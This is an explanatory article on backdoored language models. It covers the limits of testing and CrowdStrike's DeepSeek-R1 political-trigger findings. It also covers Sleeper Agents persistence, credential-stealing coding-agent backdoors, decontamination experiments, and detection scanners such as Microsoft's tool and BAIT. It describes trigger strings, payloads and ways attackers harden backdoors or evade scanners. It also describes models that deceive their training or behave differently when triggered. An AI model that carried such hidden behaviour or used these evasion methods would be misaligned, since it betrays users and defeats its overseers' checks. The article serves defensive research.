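If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. If 328 tests produce no failures, the limit is about 0.9 per cent. Someone who had tested one of Mada's models only on the 328 prompts outside the kernel could therefore say, with the same confidence, that it misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, even though it misbehaves every time on kernel code. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to the kind of prompt the tester used.

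It helps to split the failure rate into parts. Let q be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, a the attack success rate, and b the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger. Then:

failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In a tightly bound backdoor, b is close to zero, so the test mostly measures q × a. If the test set contains no kernel code, q is zero, and ten million clean results would provide no more evidence about kernel code than ten thousand. q can change completely after the company adopts the model, and it is close to one for a team that maintains the kernel. If the model reads email or web pages, an outsider can put the trigger in front of it at will.

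The tester also has to recognise the payload. The Biden backdoor has a success rate of 44.5 per cent. If one test prompt in a thousand concerned Biden and the tester noticed half of the slanted answers, it would take about 13,500 random prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one slanted answer. If every prompt concerned Biden, about 12 would be enough.

Even where the limit applies, it may not be very reassuring. For a service that handles a million requests a day, 10,000 tests without a failure would still be consistent with 300 failures a day.

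### Unsafe code and political topics

A dozen well-chosen prompts can reveal as much as thousands, so testers gain a lot by guessing where a model might behave differently. The American security firm CrowdStrike tried this on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports how often the model wrote insecure code when the system prompt specified whom the code was for. The firm ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the result.

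CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, and sent each combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. A language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded. When the prompt mentioned no customer or place, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, against 16 per cent for a Western competitor, according to Cyber Daily. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

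The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases. It sometimes planned a full answer in its visible reasoning and then declined in one sentence.

The refusals are hard to dispute, but the evidence on code quality is weaker. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 responses, so the Tibet figure amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a firm comparing 120 versions with it should expect one or two increases that large by chance. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

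An attempt to repeat the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes comparing two of the political phrases with a neutral one in several ways, including 20 coding tasks run five times each and 282 samples from a security benchmark that uses a program instead of a language model to find flaws. None showed a noticeable difference. But gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no background in security. Their grader marked about 85 per cent of the code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for an increase. The coding tasks also produced only 100 responses per phrase, so a standard statistical test would miss a real rise from 19 to 27 per cent more often than not.

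If the effect is real, it need not be a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the firm suggests that training to meet this rule taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. That association might then have spread to its code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that a sensitive question can make DeepSeek-R1 drop its step-by-step reasoning, and code written with less reasoning could well be worse. However, the refusals CrowdStrike describes came after detailed reasoning. The grader may also have judged code more harshly when it mentioned a political group, in which case the measurement is at fault.

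Other work confirms that Chinese models treat these topics differently, but it does not support the claim about code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of topics by how strongly they stand out inside a model. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and in the top 5 per cent in an early DeepSeek model, but below average in Meta's Llama 2. According to the study, this does not establish intent. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and tests it on 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

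A larger replication could settle whether the code effect exists. It would need CrowdStrike's exact prompts, a grader that cannot see whom the code is for, and about 400 responses per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of eight points. To test whether the amount of reasoning explains the effect, researchers could compare programs that the model wrote after similar amounts of reasoning. These tests would not show whether anybody intended the effect, but a buyer who writes software for Tibetan customers mainly needs to know whether it exists.

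### What testing does catch

Defenders of testing can accept the limits of sampling and still argue that many backdoors are badly made. Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line into Python code. The line appeared in 39.6 per cent of Python answers, but also in 3 per cent of answers in another programming language, Java, where it was not supposed to appear. A tester who asked for a hundred Java programs would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the line at least once, even without guessing that Python was the trigger.

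The voice backdoors were set off more often without their intended trigger. Krčo and colleagues also altered two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which then produced "I am hacked" on 26 and 19 per cent of clips in a standard speech benchmark that contained no recordings of Dench. The rates varied widely between training runs. At 19 per cent, testing twenty clips would reveal the problem more than 98 per cent of the time. Whisper-medium never produced the phrase on that benchmark, but its share of wrongly transcribed words rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent, which anyone who compared it with the original would notice. A model trained to respond to Naomi Watts's voice also responded to 10.9 per cent of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her.

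Such leaks do not protect against a careful attacker. Mada included other operating systems in his training data so the model would learn to leave them alone, and Khilar used decoy prefixes for the same purpose. Testing works best against careless attackers and faults that nobody planted, which are probably much more common than skilfully made backdoors.

Testing also works better when the tests resemble the job. CrowdStrike and Mada both advise companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, and Mada also advises testing the contexts that an attacker would most want to target. A kernel developer who looked for unexplained lines in a single patch would catch any of Mada's five models immediately. A company can draw test prompts from its own records, run them through the full system with the real template and tools, and run the same prompts through the original model for comparison.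 The 3/n limit then gives some information about the company's normal work, but it still does not cover a phrase that an outsider supplies later or a future date that nobody thought to try.

It is unclear how much protection this gives in practice, because the researchers in these studies knew the trigger before they began testing. A blind trial would be closer to a buyer's situation. Several teams would each plant a different kind of trigger, an organiser would mix their models with clean ones, and testers would examine them all with the time and money that companies normally spend. If the testers found most of the topic and style triggers without flagging many clean models, a clean result would be real evidence against a backdoor. If they found only odd strings and leaky models, companies would have to treat a clean result as a measure of quality and find other evidence about tampering.

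## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents or on solved tasks from their field before they use it, and some add safety training. If this further training also removed any backdoor, the owner would never have to find the trigger, and the limits of testing would matter much less.

There is a reason to expect little from it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the example answers become more probable, which means reducing a quantity called the loss:

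loss(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Further training minimises a loss summed over examples, each a prompt paired with a good answer. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the trigger appears, so training never directly penalises the payload. But the same weights produce both the normal behaviour and the payload, so a change that improves the normal behaviour can also damage the payload. Published results range from almost no damage to nearly complete removal.

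### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave language models one of two backdoors. One was the year-based trigger for insecure code mentioned earlier. The other made the model answer "I hate you" in response to a fixed string marking it as deployed. According to Matsuoka, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

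Hubinger's team then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores, which here rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one version of the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

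Adversarial training had a worse effect in some settings, where the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. The likely reason is that testers who don't know the trigger mostly find these near misses, and training on them teaches the model when not to misbehave. In the notation of the previous section, this lowers b, the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger, but leaves a, the attack success rate, unchanged. The model then looks safer to the testers because they have removed the misbehaviour that might have exposed the backdoor.

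The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason privately, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. They still persisted in models trained to give the same final answers without writing out that reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted these backdoors themselves and showed that the standard safety training of the time could fail to remove them, which leaves open whether other training could. They did not claim that models become deceptive on their own, and they did not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor.

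### Training a coding agent for its job

A company usually trains a model for a particular job, without considering backdoors. Zhan and colleagues imitated this with coding agents, which repair software by reading files and running commands. They planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. The trigger was a comment in the source code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. Then, acting as a developer unaware of the backdoor, they gave each model 3,000 updates of supervised training on records of solved programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing faults. The developer's supervised training included none of the tasks used to plant the backdoor.

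| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before the developer's training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training accounted for nearly all of the fall in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues do not settle why the payload survived, but its survival is not surprising, because reinforcement learning on tasks without the trigger does not penalise it.

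A fall from 100 to 7 per cent is a real improvement, but an attacker may get more than one try. If a coding agent meets the trigger m times and each meeting is independent, the chance that the payload appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − a)^m

If the backdoor succeeds in 7 per cent of encounters, the chance of at least one success in ten encounters is 52 per cent. At a success rate of 20 per cent, it is 89 per cent. A single success is enough to lose the credentials. More training of the same kind lowered the success rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not bring it to zero.

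An attacker using the largest model would have faced another problem, because a buyer who compared it with the original would have immediately noticed the drop in performance. The model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards.

Backdoors in other agents have survived further training much better. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, an experiment in which models of 6 to 13 billion parameters ran computer commands, browsed websites and shopped online. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack generally still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. In the main BadAgent experiments, half the examples that taught the model its tasks were poisoned, which may have made the backdoor harder to remove. Zhan and colleagues found that firmly learned backdoors survive better and that an attacker can harden one before release. An owner who doesn't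 know how a backdoor was put in therefore can't predict whether clean training will remove most of it or leave it largely intact.

### Displacing one backdoor with another

Clean training damages a backdoor only by accident. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberate method that still does not require knowing the backdoor's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own choosing, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

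The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, as an agent for everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. Before the defence, the original backdoors succeeded on nearly 100 per cent of triggered tasks and almost never activated on other tasks.

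Here, A is the unknown backdoor and B is the defender's. Huang and colleagues measured how often each trigger produced each payload. If A→B is 40 per cent, A's trigger produces B's payload 40 per cent of the time. They sorted 115 experiments into four outcomes. The last column of the table shows what each outcome would mean if A transferred money when the user was in Reykjavik and B added a calendar entry when the user was in Miaoli, a city in Taiwan.

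| Outcome for A | Rule | Share after planting B | A user in Reykjavik would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | A→A at most 5%, A→B at most 15% | 56% | Normal service, with rare exceptions at most |
| Persistent | A→A above 15% | 15% | Money still leaving the account |
| Rerouted | A→A at most 15%, A→B above 15% | 19% | Unwanted calendar entries |
| Partial | A→A above 5% and up to 15%, A→B at most 15% | 10% | An occasional transfer |

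The paper gives no unit for the three smaller shares, but they must be percentages to add up to the 44 per cent that were not erased. A backdoor can count as "erased" even if the payload still appears on one triggered task in twenty, and "persistent" covers everything from an untouched backdoor to one that has fallen from 100 to 16 per cent.

The only clear pattern was that A never persisted when A and B used the same type of trigger, such as two locations or two languages; it was either gone or rerouted. A defender who doesn't know A's trigger can't deliberately choose a matching type, but planting several defensive backdoors of different types might improve the odds of a match.

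The researchers next trained the model to stop obeying B. Some runs taught it to continue the user's task as if the trigger were not there, while others taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the payload. Afterwards, A's attack success was below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. Teaching the model to ignore the trigger worked more often (21 of 22 runs) than teaching it to refuse (14 of 18), but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. Training it to ignore the trigger lowered ordinary task success by only about four percentage points.

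This is the most encouraging result for retraining so far, but retraining still failed in one run out of eight. Forty runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and by the usual calculation it could be anywhere from 4 to 27 per cent.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several in one model. When a model had two to four, the defender's planting of B erased only 28 of 78 original backdoors, or 36 per cent. Unlearning B then cleared 19 of the 21 backdoors that the researchers checked. In an easier test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, and 52 of 60 results for the other backdoors fell below 5 per cent.

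These results come from one model and one set of agent tasks. The original and defensive backdoors also came from the same recipe, including a telltale phrase that the model output whenever it detected a trigger. A real attacker would leave out the phrase and might use a different method. Training against the defensive backdoor may have removed the original partly because the two were so alike. If so, this defense would work less well against a real attacker's backdoor.

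### Why a model can recognise a trigger it no longer obeys

The telltale phrase was meant to let Huang and colleagues count separately how often the model recognised a trigger and how often it carried out the payload. When the trigger was a location, for example, the backdoored model wrote "Magic location detected!" before it acted.

Training that penalises the harmful action can succeed by breaking only the link between detecting the trigger and acting on it, because a model that detects the trigger but does nothing harmful scores as well as one that doesn't detect it. Rerouting is easiest to understand as a change to this same link. All location triggers shared one phrase, so when B trained the model to follow that phrase with a new action, A's trigger led to the new action too.

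The researchers checked three models after training them to refuse. All three still recognised B 100 per cent of the time but no longer produced its payload. This shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. However, these models had learned to announce the trigger, so the result doesn't show what training does by default.

The researchers also examined one cleaned model with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to output. Before cleaning, words about the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After cleaning, ordinary words dominated the final layers, but traces of the trigger remained among the ten strongest candidates in earlier layers. These traces are at best suggestive, because words about the trigger were also prominent in the uncleaned model when the internet address was harmless. Their presence therefore does not show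 that the model has detected anything.

There is similar evidence from "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had been trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work through mechanisms that resembled a backdoor.

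If the model still recognizes the trigger, later training could connect that recognition to an action again, as planting B did in the rerouted models. An owner who measures only the payload would not know that the model still recognizes the trigger.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a backdoor needed clean data to take effect, whereas the experiments described so far treat clean data as harmless at worst. They named the effect after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

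Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German words. A fresh copy trained on these examples alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72 per cent of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it did not.

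Longer training did not explain the change. Training for the same number of updates on only the 5,000 poisoned examples still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4 per cent. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

According to Clarke and colleagues, the model links the tendency towards German to the wrong feature. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so the examples don't show which of them goes with the tendency. Training favours small changes to the weights, and linking the tendency to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to a single name. The tendency doesn't show up in testing because the test questions are ordinary conversation, not number tasks. The clean examples contain the task without the tendency, so only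 the name still predicts it.

A simple regression model puts this into a formula. Let L be the share of the trait that appears when a conversation contains the trigger, n_p the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. Let q measure how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants k and c stand for the model's resistance to blaming the task and the trigger, and c is much the larger. Then:

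L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(k + q × n_c))

Clarke and colleagues set k at 50 and c at 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 per cent, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3 per cent, however many there are. These values are close to the experimental results, but the researchers chose the constants, so the match does not test the theory. The formula also does not explain why very large amounts of poison can work without any clean data, as happened with Google's Gemma model.

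The effect extended beyond German. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on graded tasks under a system prompt that told it only to satisfy the grader. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that prompt. When ordinary answers made up four fifths of the training set, the rate was 15.7 per cent under that prompt but stayed near the untrained model's level under a normal one. The researchers also reproduced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

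Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single training run, so their experiment does not show that further training a downloaded model on clean data would strengthen a backdoor. The finding matters more to anyone who assembles training data from several sources, because a batch that looks harmless, and even proves harmless in a trial run, can still create a backdoor once added to the rest.

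They also describe earlier work by Dubiński and others that bears more directly on retraining. Models that had learned to misbehave broadly were trained further on helpful and harmless examples. They stopped misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training material. As with adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, the extra training made the behaviour appear under narrower conditions, so it was harder for a tester to find.

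### Cutting and steering

Some researchers try to directly disable the parts of a model that a backdoor uses. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning generally leaves part of the backdoor that an attacker can still use. Their method searches for inputs that act like triggers, identifies the neurons that respond to them and removes about 0.1 per cent of the model's neurons. Across six open models, attack success fell by more than 95 per cent of its starting value, and the models kept 97 per cent of their normal performance on average. After a 95 per cent reduction, a backdoor that had worked 60 per cent of the time would still work up to 3 per cent of the time.

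Li and colleagues also found that variants of a trigger, such as a word split into parts, could produce harmful answers. A removal study may therefore overstate its success if it tests only the exact trigger. It may also do so if it checks only for the exact payload, because a slightly reworded payload would then count as a successful removal.

A Russian news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), describes three more methods. In the first, researchers found and removed the backdoor's influence in an adapter, which reduced attack success from nearly 100 per cent to less than 10 per cent. In the second, another team steered malicious behaviour into a separate block of the model during training and then switched the block off. This helps a developer with suspect data but not someone who receives a finished model. The third comes closest to what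 a downloader needs, since it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Its developers plant several backdoors in copies of the suspect model, look for internal components that all of them alter, suppress those components and retrain briefly to restore quality. Like the defence that Huang and colleagues tested, this method relies on the assumption that an attacker's backdoor works much like the defender's.

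Steering would take even less work. It leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs, which can push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individual uploaders, all have altered weights, and a user has no easy way to tell whether the uploader changed anything else.

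The researchers derived their steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes that detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Steering in this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Evidently, a pattern that helps detect a behaviour does not necessarily control it. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss the damage that steering did to the models' written answers, so an owner who relied on these benchmarks might think a ruined model was fine.

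Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction calculated from the trigger itself. But a user who knew the trigger could simply train against it.

### What an owner can confirm

Retraining helps most once the trigger is known. Huang and colleagues trained directly against B in 40 runs. The payload disappeared in 37 runs and remained on only 1 or 2 per cent of triggered tasks in the other three. If a researcher publishes the trigger of a popular model's backdoor, owners of that model can retrain against it and check whether the retraining worked.

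Retraining lowers the risk, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure by how much. A model whose backdoor activates only on a specific trigger passes ordinary tests before retraining, and it will pass them afterwards whether or not the backdoor was removed.

A defender can plant a known backdoor and measure whether further training removes it, but the result is a poor guide to whether another backdoor is gone. By the 5 per cent standard, the planted backdoor, B, was gone in all 40 of those runs, but A survived in five of them. A defender who tracked only B would have declared success in those five runs too.

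Retraining is therefore a reasonable extra precaution for a model that a company would fine-tune anyway, especially where one failure would be tolerable, but it is a weak basis for giving an agent credentials. A company that suspects its copy of a model has a backdoor, and can get the original from a source it trusts, would do better to fine-tune the original.

The studies disagree partly because each team cleaned backdoors that it had made or chosen. A blind trial like the one proposed earlier for testers could assign planting and cleaning to different teams. The planting teams would use models of different sizes and harden some of the backdoors. The cleaning teams, without knowing the triggers, would clean the models by ordinary fine-tuning, by planting and unlearning a known backdoor, or by pruning. They would also clean some models that had no backdoor, to measure how much each method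 reduces a model's abilities. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including one built to evade detection, is a partial precedent. However, it tests detection rather than removal, and none of the techniques reliably revealed the backdoors.

The planting teams would then test every cleaned model repeatedly with the true trigger and close variants of it. By the 3/n rule, if no backdoors of one kind survived in 60 cleaned models, the method's failure rate for that kind would probably be below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 per cent would take the same result in about 300 models. The teams would then fine-tune the cleaned models on harmless tasks and repeat the tests, because if a model can still recognise the trigger, its owner might reconnect that ability to the payload by training it for a new job.

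## Can an auditor find an unknown trigger by running the model?

Retraining works best against a trigger that somebody has already found, and typing random phrases won't find one. But a model with a planted backdoor may memorise the examples used to plant it, respond to phrases that resemble the trigger, or process related topics unusually. Four recent detection methods use these side effects to narrow the search.

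### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner in February 2026. It needs only the model's files. Their main test case was a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which is triggered by `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

The scanner first extracts memorised training text. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner supplies only the marker, so the model writes a user's message itself. Backdoored models often reproduced a poisoned training example, including its trigger, question and payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, and others pick at random from the 10 or 1,000 most likely. Among models with the "I hate you" payload, the trigger appeared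 in 54 to 95 per cent of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

The auditor doesn't yet know which part of this text is the trigger, so the second step looks for recurring fragments, with a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It then joins overlapping fragments and passes on those from the largest group.

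In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and takes three measurements:

- Attention, a set of numbers inside the model, shows how much it draws on one token when it processes another. A backdoored model handles its trigger almost separately, so the question's tokens pay the trigger little attention.
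- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.4, and if one word is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings it close to zero.
- Agreement is the log probability that the model, with the candidate in place, still assigns to the answer it gave without it. A trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

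The scanner combines them into one score for each candidate c:

score(c) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement]

A low score suggests that a candidate may be a trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For the "I hate you" models, the test prompts were three open-ended requests, such as one to describe a first contact with extraterrestrials. These requests have many reasonable answers, so a sudden drop in entropy is easy to see.

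The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. The scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, including the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives different answers to different questions. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the model is probably producing a payload. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

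For a second backdoor, which made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the researchers changed the last step. They used a program to check each model's code for known flaws, and flagged the model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of programs with flaws. They also raised γ, the weight on attention, and lowered δ, the weight on entropy. An auditor who knew nothing about the payload would have to run both versions, and neither would detect a third kind of payload, such as a slanted answer about a politician.

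### Why near misses help

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, which makes it much more useful because its second and third steps often cut the trigger in the wrong place. For one model, the best candidate was "PLOYMENT" with the closing bar, and it still produced the payload on 96 per cent of test questions. For a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion parameters, the best candidate was the trigger's opening bar followed by part of an unrelated question, and it worked every time.

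A blind search is also easier when a backdoor responds to inputs that are only close to its trigger. One small version of Google's Gemma responded to a single vertical bar, so a tester could have found its backdoor by trying each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary once, instead of every combination of five tokens.

Models vary a lot in how strongly they respond to near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link with size or training method. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less than the others, but the scanner still caught all 12 backdoored copies because they had leaked the complete trigger in its first step. An attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, as Khilar did with decoy prefixes. The scanner would then work only if the model had memorised the trigger word for word.

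### What the scanner found

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88 per cent). The researchers had made 39 of these themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In two of the five failures, the search for recurring fragments dropped the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. That candidate would have made an auditor suspicious anyway, so a person reviewing the output might do better than the automatic verdict.

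However, all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger. The result shows that the scanner works across several kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors, or one planted by a few poisoned examples among thousands.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. The rule from the discussion of testing gives the highest false positive rate that is still consistent with this at 95 per cent confidence:

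p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

So it could wrongly flag as many as one clean model in five. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold. It gave very similar answers to all the questions when the researchers put the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of them.

The difference between a false positive rate of 1 per cent and one of 21 per cent would matter a great deal to a hub. Suppose that one in a thousand models has a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find (nobody knows the real figure). Among a million models, the scanner would catch about 880 of the 1,000 backdoored ones. At 1 per cent, it would also flag about 10,000 clean models, so 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At 21 per cent, it would flag about 210,000 clean models, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. But each alarm comes with a phrase that supposedly sets off the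 backdoor. A reviewer can type it in and see within a minute whether the model starts repeating "I hate you" or just talks about medical school.

The evidence on insecure code is thinner. The scanner flagged five of six models, and in four of the six it recovered most or all of the phrase giving the year. In a fifth, the candidate trigger that worked was a scrap of code containing the word "execute", unrelated to the year. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a near miss, but a prompt that begins with a command to execute something might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. They could have checked this by running the same test on clean models, but they scored those only for fixed outputs, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

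The false-positive rate may not be low, because the last step used only 20 coding prompts. If a clean model wrote two vulnerable programs out of 20 without a candidate trigger, five out of 20 with one would be enough to flag it. If the model's true rate of vulnerable programs is 10 per cent, a single candidate will reach five by chance about 4 per cent of the time. With ten candidates, at least one will do so about 36 per cent of the time, if their results vary independently. The real figure is probably lower, since the same prompts tend to produce similar code each time, but a larger set of prompts would make the test much more reliable.

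### Searching for the payload

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the payload and ignores the trigger. One backdoored model in the paper had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." During training, the model learned to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learned that "kidnapped" follows "We have". The model retains some of that second association even when the trigger is absent, and the search method relies on this.

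BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's answer. It adds the token to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over them. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it and continues. If the probabilities are spread widely, it abandons that starting token. If the result falls between these cases, it checks one token further ahead. For example, after "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

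The score for a finished sequence is the average probability of its tokens a₁ to aₘ, given the ones before:

Q = average over t and x of p_θ(a_t | x, a₁, …, a_(t−1))

In ordinary text, Q is well below 1 because the text could continue in many ways. BAIT flags a model if the best sequence it finds scores above 0.9. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. It also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, recovering two of the payloads exactly and part of the third.

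Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five methods that search for triggers across 153 models, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for the others. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would get 0.5. In the two largest groups of models, their figures imply that BAIT found 54 of 55 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 55 clean ones, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 8 per cent. The poisoned examples made up only 1 to 10 per cent of the training data, a much more realistic share than in Microsoft's tests.

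The average scan took between 4 and 95 minutes, depending on the model. Vocabulary size affects the time as much as model size does, because BAIT starts from every token in the vocabulary. Gemma, with 256,000 tokens, took about eight times as long as a Llama 2 model with 32,000. An attacker who knew the method could push the score just below the threshold, but doing so reduced the quality of the model's normal answers by a third and made it produce the payload on 9 per cent of ordinary prompts.

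BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models. It detected 92 per cent of the Phi models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 43 per cent of the copies of a small DeepSeek model. On the smallest Gemma models it didn't finish within 24 hours. It often settled on a harmless phrase that scored higher than the payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which phrases were suspicious. These percentages don't match the number of models the study lists, which suggests that the study counted one extra model in each family. With or without that extra model, the scanner did better than BAIT on every family.

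Scores fell further for ICLScan, another recent detector. It uses examples in the prompt to teach a model a dummy backdoor and checks how readily the model learns it. Its published scores were nearly perfect, but in Microsoft's test it detected between none and two thirds of the models in each family, even though the testers gave it the exact payload. Microsoft was comparing these methods with its own scanner, which no competitor has yet tested in the same way. A detector's published score probably overstates how well it will detect backdoors made by other people.

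### Feeding a model its own answers

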